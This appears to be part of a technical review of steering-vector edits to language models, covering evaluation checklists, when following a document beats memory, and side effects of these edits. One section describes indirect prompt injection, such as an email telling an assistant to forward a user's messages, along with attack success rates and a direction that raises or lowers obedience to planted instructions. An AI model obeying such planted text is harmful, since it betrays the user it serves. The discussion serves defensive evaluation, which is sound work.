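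Researchers disagree about whether a steering vector's overlap with safety directions predicts weaker refusals. If it does, a developer could measure the cosine similarity between a new vector and the model's refusal direction, and perhaps remove the shared part. Otherwise, the developer would have to test the steered model to find out whether refusals have weakened.

Ong and colleagues favor testing a vector's effect on refusal over inferring it from the vector's similarity to the refusal direction. They report no positive correlation between the two, but their figures are less conclusive. Three versions of the analysis, all using the same 26 vectors in Gemma-3-4B, gave correlations of 0.01, 0.24 and 0.05. With so few vectors, a measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.57. The data can't rule out a moderate relationship, but they don't support treating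 low similarity as proof that an edit is safe.

Results from one model may not carry over to another. The main shift between long and short replies accounted for more of the effect on safety behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B than in the Gemma models, where much of the effect was separate from that shift. The study used borderline requests, not deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, so it provides little evidence about how well an edited model would resist such attempts.

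### What to test before using an edit

Each test needs a limit set in advance, the unedited model as a baseline and, ideally, a matched control.

1. **Fluency.** Measure perplexity on ordinary text, and check free-form replies for repetition, changes in length and failure to finish. Allow enough tokens to tell a long reply from an endless one.
2. **Knowledge.** Ask questions without a document and score both multiple-choice and written answers. Include questions the unedited model gets wrong, and report how many answers change in each direction. An edit that flips 5% of answers evenly needs about 1,900 questions for an even chance of meeting a 1-point limit, but only about 210 for a 3-point limit.
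3. **Reasoning.** Use problems that require a written solution of several steps, with many more than 64 questions. Check separately whether the model overlooks quantities stated in the problem.
4. **Long context.** Place facts at different points in documents as long as those the system will handle, and measure both retrieval and the effect the edit is meant to have. Either can fail as the prompt grows.
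5. **Refusals.** Include harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless requests that resemble them. An edit can make a model refuse too little or too much, and a single average could hide both. Have people check a sample of the judge's labels.
6. **Inputs where the edit should do nothing.** For a context edit, these include bare questions, passages that agree with the model's memory, and ordinary conversation. Count every answer that changes, even if accuracy stays the same. If the edit has a gate, record how often it opens on these inputs.

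## When following the source gives the wrong answer

A context edit can do exactly what its designers intended and still leave the user worse off, because the document may be wrong. This happens in the example from Anand and colleagues in which ContextFocus makes Llama-3.1-8B repeat a passage's claim that France's official language is Irish instead of correcting it. After another passage, the steered model gives the United Kingdom's currency as the Swedish krona, while the unsteered model corrects the passage. Knowledge-conflict benchmarks count both steered replies as successes. (The first passage also states that Batman, an American character, comes from France, and even the unsteered model did not correct that.)

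The steered model follows the test prompt's instruction to answer according to the context, but it presents the false claim as fact. Answering "According to the passage, it is Irish" would follow the same instruction without misleading anyone.

Some users, such as those who want a translation or summary, need a faithful account of a text whether or not it is true. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies cases where a model silently overrides a document it should follow. Steering Gemma-3-27B along a residual-stream direction raised its faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 test cases. The paper treats this as an existence proof, since the analysis behind the direction used only 82 hand-selected document pairs. The effect collapsed at about twice the best steering strength.

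### When the edit pays

Let $q$ be the share of conflicts in which the document is right, and suppose the model's stored answer is right in the rest. With $c$ for the context-answer rate and $m$ for the memory-answer rate, the expected accuracy is

$$A = q\,c + (1-q)\,m$$

If steering raises $c$ by $a$ and lowers $m$ by $b$, it improves accuracy when

$$q > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

On one-step ConFiQA questions, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's context-answer rate from 35.27% to 70.87% and lowered its memory-answer rate from 32.33% to 9.27%. With $a = 35.60$ and $b = 23.06$, the edit helps when the document is right in more than about 39% of conflicts. With the opinion prompt, steering raised the context-answer rate from 70.40% to 77.53% and lowered the memory-answer rate from 15.40% to 7.60%, so the threshold is about 52%.

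This calculation uses Anand and colleagues' published rates, but they do not make it themselves. It assumes that the rates don't depend on whether the document is right. The table gives the threshold, in percent, for each of their comparisons.

| Model | Questions | Standard prompt | Opinion prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One step | 39 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-step, one false fact | 40 | 44 |
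| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-step, several false facts | 15 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | One step | 41 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | Multi-step, one false fact | 26 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | Multi-step, several false facts | 0 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | One step | 54 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Multi-step, one false fact | 51 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Multi-step, several false facts | 33 | 56 |

A low threshold means steering lost few memory answers compared with the context answers it gained. The 60% and 56% for the largest model come from changes of only 2.4 to 3.6 points, which are too small to measure well with 1,500 questions.

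Steering can greatly raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the document is right. On one-step questions with the standard prompt, it raises the 8B model's expected accuracy from 35% to 65% if the document is right in 90% of conflicts, but lowers it from 33% to 15% if the document is right in only 10%.

Steering looks much worse as a replacement for the opinion prompt. On the same questions, steering with the standard prompt produces nearly the same rate of context answers as the opinion prompt without steering, but 6 percentage points fewer memory answers. Steering is therefore better only if the document is right in more than about 93% of conflicts.

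Accuracy also gives a false answer the same score as no answer. If a false answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the expected score is $(2q-1)(c-m)$. Steering increased $c-m$ in every comparison in the table, so it raises this score whenever $q$ exceeds 50%, regardless of the model.

The assumption about the rates is probably wrong. A model may accept a plausible recent update without steering while resisting a claim about the Swedish krona. The edit would then gain less on correct documents, and the threshold would rise. If the gain in the first example were 15 points instead of 35.6, the threshold would be 61%. To find the threshold for a real system, a developer would need to measure $a$ on correct documents and $b$ on incorrect ones.

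### Outdated, mistaken and planted documents

Because $q$ covers only conflicts, it can be far lower than the share of all documents that are right. Suppose the document is right with probability $r_d$ and the model's memory with probability $r_m$, independently. Ignoring cases where both are wrong,

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{r_d}{1-r_d}\cdot\frac{1-r_m}{r_m}$$

If the source and the model are each right 95% of the time, $q$ is only 50%. If the model is right only half the time and the source's accuracy is unchanged, $q$ is 95%. Steering toward the same document collection can therefore be justified on subjects the model knows badly and harmful on subjects it knows well. Anand and colleagues use one steering strength for all inputs and list this as a limitation.

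The Starbucks example reverses when the document is outdated. An old article names a previous chief executive, but a model trained after Brian Niccol's appointment may have learned of it. Steering the model toward the article would make it more likely to give the old name.

Planted documents are a harder problem because an attacker chooses which question to corrupt. A collection that is right in 95% of conflicts can still be wrong every time on that question. ConFiQA can serve as a rough test, since its passages are fluent text written around false facts. The context-answer rate is then the attacker's success rate, and ContextFocus doubled it in Llama-3.1-8B on one-step questions.

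Other ways of making models follow a passage have a similar drawback. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) counted two kinds of error in knowledge conflicts. In an over-confidence error, the model keeps its stored answer despite the passage. In an incorrect-match error, it gives up its stored answer but takes a wrong one from misleading context. On SQuAD questions, prompts designed for faithfulness cut over-confidence errors from 16.4% to 9.0% but raised incorrect-match errors from 7.1% to 14.1%, so the total barely changed. Decoding methods cut over-confidence errors by the same amount but raised incorrect-match errors to 16.4%, so the total was higher than with no intervention. The paper reports that over-confidence errors fell by 6.65 points on average and incorrect-match errors rose by 6.42, but its figures for the two datasets average to a fall of 6.42 and a rise of 6.65.

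In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used NQ-Swap to build context-faithfulness edits with five methods, including difference in means and linear probes, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The edits largely preserved fluency, benchmark scores and answers to questions without a document. But when the context contained distracting information, accuracy fell with every method, and the steered models were more likely to use irrelevant or misleading text. Adding training examples that paired bare questions with the stored answer did not prevent this. Tests without a document would miss the problem, so an evaluation should also include irrelevant and misleading passages.

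### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A retrieved document can contain commands as well as false claims. For example, an email that an assistant is summarizing might contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

Current models remain vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a language-model judge marked 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as legitimate steps in the user's task.

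Whether a model follows malicious text also depends on how the text reaches it. *TRACER* (2026) tested six training snapshots of models that had learned to resist malicious follow-up messages in a conversation. Presenting the same attack text as a retrieved document raised its average success rate from 18% to 53%.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a context-grounding vector makes a model more likely to obey instructions in a retrieved page. Goyal and Daumé used distractors only to test whether irrelevant text changed the answer. The risk is still a reasonable inference, because the vector that Lou and colleagues learned from false claims also made Llama-3.1-8B much more likely to follow the MemoTrap instructions. But those instructions were the task itself, and a model might treat commands in a retrieved page differently.

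*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a defence against hidden instructions, gives more direct evidence that a residual edit can increase obedience to retrieved text. It uses as a direction the difference between a model's mean activations on hidden instructions it followed and on those it resisted. Across five models, subtracting this direction from every token of retrieved text cut the attack success rate on held-out tests from 21–100% to 0–17%. Adding it raised the rate in the four models where a rise was measurable, for example from 13.5% to 55.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding matched random directions never raised the rate.

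A context-grounding vector might have little in common with this direction, and ContextFocus applies its edit to tokens after the prompt rather than to the retrieved text. Running an injection benchmark with and without the grounding edit, using a matched control, would be a better test of side effects than measuring the cosine similarity between the vector and this direction, which is easy but predicts them poorly.

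Because the two edits act on different tokens, a developer could apply both. CounterSteer needs the serving software to mark where retrieved text begins and ends. It resists only some of the attacks that change a detail of an action the user requested, such as the recipient of an email. It also reduces performance more on tasks that require reasoning about the edited text.

That last drawback could undo part of the grounding edit. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, found that defences resist hidden instructions largely by suppressing untrusted text, which harms tasks such as translation that must preserve it. Their benchmark records whether a model obeys an instruction, processes it as text or ignores it. The most faithful model scored 96.5% on fidelity but 47.8% on security, while the most secure defences scored 99.3% on security and 71.0% to 73.9% on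 fidelity. A test of the combined edits should record the same three outcomes, since a low attack success rate alone could mean that the model is ignoring the document.

### Letting the user's purpose decide

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) introduces Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), which has a strict mode for users who want what the document claims and a truth mode for users who want what is true. IGD changes how the model picks each token, not the residual stream, but a steering method would also have to choose between following the document and giving the true answer.

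At each step, IGD obtains next-token probabilities from the user's original prompt ($p_{\text{user}}$), from a prompt to follow a relevant snippet of the document ($p_{\text{ctx}}$), and from an average of three prompts to answer from memory ($p_{\text{mem}}$). It combines them as

$$p_{\text{final}} \propto p_{\text{user}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}}{p_{\text{mem}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

IGD favours the document when $\lambda$ is positive and memory when it is negative. For example, if "Irish" has a probability of 0.9 under the document prompt and 0.1 under the memory prompts, setting $\lambda=-0.5$ divides its score by 3. IGD keeps $\lambda$ near zero when the document and memory prompts agree. Otherwise, it chooses the sign based on the mode and how confident each set of predictions is. It starts with a prior in favour of the document of 90% in strict mode and 30% in truth mode. Before any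 of this, a filter can replace the whole answer with the remembered one if the evidence for that answer is strong enough.

Warning Qwen2.5-14B that the context might be wrong did not stop misleading passages from lowering its accuracy. The model answered 91.5% of NQ-Swap questions correctly without a document, but only 42.0% with a misleading passage and the warning. IGD raised the latter figure to 77.0%. In strict mode on the same dataset, IGD raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 63.0% to 81.0%.

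Truth mode lowered the five tested models' accuracy by 2.4 to 4.8 points, averaged over three benchmarks with correct documents, and raised it by 23 to 48 points on three with misleading documents. By the same break-even reasoning as before, it would raise overall accuracy if the context misled the model on more than about 5% to 15% of questions, depending on the model.

That estimate probably makes the method look better than it is. In all three benchmarks with misleading documents, Jin and colleagues treat the original answer as the true one, so favoring memory helps in every conflict. The ContextFocus tests have the opposite bias, because they reward always following the passage. IGD assesses memory partly by checking whether the three memory prompts give the same answer, but a model can repeat an outdated name as consistently as a current one.

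### When the prompt is newer than the model

Programming is a natural test of outdated memory, because libraries change after a model's training ends. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to solve Python problems. They then repeated each problem with a notice that a function or operator the model had used no longer existed, or that a new function had replaced it.

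The models mostly did not follow the notices. The 8B model used the supposedly removed function in 83% of its solutions and the supposedly removed operator in 89%. When the notice named a replacement, the share of solutions using only the old function fell to 52%, but another 14% used both the old function and the replacement.

The notices were invented, so most solutions that ignored them still ran correctly in real Python. If the notices had been true, the same code would have failed. The study therefore shows which source the models used, and Bae and colleagues stress that neither label means the answer is correct.

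Steering had little effect. Among answers that did not already use the desired source, steering the 8B model toward the prompt changed 10.5% and 5.7% on the two sets of coding problems, and steering it toward memory changed 26.1% and 20.0%. The sign of the vector may be part of the reason. The published method subtracts the average for regular prompts from the average for conflicting ones, then adds this difference to favour memory or subtracts it to favour the prompt. Anand and colleagues add a similar difference to favour the prompt. Trying both signs would be an easy way to check this.

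Even without steering, the models relied on the prompt more for some subjects than for others. When the prompt simply stated a false capital city, the 8B model still gave the stored one 99% of the time. When it stated a false Olympic champion, a less familiar kind of fact, the model repeated the false name 77% of the time. This pattern roughly favors the more reliable source, and a fixed push toward the document could weaken it most where the model's stored facts are most accurate.

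### What deciding by reliability would require

In log-odds form, with $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the earlier formula for conflicts becomes

$$\operatorname{logit}(q) = \operatorname{logit}(r_d) - \operatorname{logit}(r_m)$$

A system could estimate both probabilities for each question and steer toward the document only when $q$ exceeds the measured threshold. If the vector works in both directions, the system could also steer toward memory when $q$ is low.

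Estimating $r_d$ requires information from outside the passage, such as who published it, when, and whether independent sources agree. The system must verify these details itself, because an attacker can write any date or author into the text and plant the same claim on several pages. The residual stream is a poor substitute for this information. Shih and colleagues found that it can encode how authoritative a claim sounds, but false claims can sound authoritative too.

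Adarsh and colleagues suggest monitoring retrieved documents using the angle between truth directions with and without context. An unusually large angle in late layers could signal a conflict, and if the directions fail to converge in middle layers, the model could be ignoring the document. They did not test either signal as a detector, and neither would show which source is right.

A probe like the one Miao and Ungar trained to predict a model's accuracy could be a starting point for estimating $r_m$. Its labels would need to reflect current facts, since a probe trained on old answers would rate outdated knowledge as reliable. Knowing which facts tend to change would also help, because a model's knowledge of a company's chief executive goes out of date faster than its knowledge of a country's capital.

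When the two estimates are close, the most useful reply gives both answers and names the source of each. But the strict matching rule penalizes such replies, so choosing an edit by its context-answer rate favours edits that stop the model from giving them.
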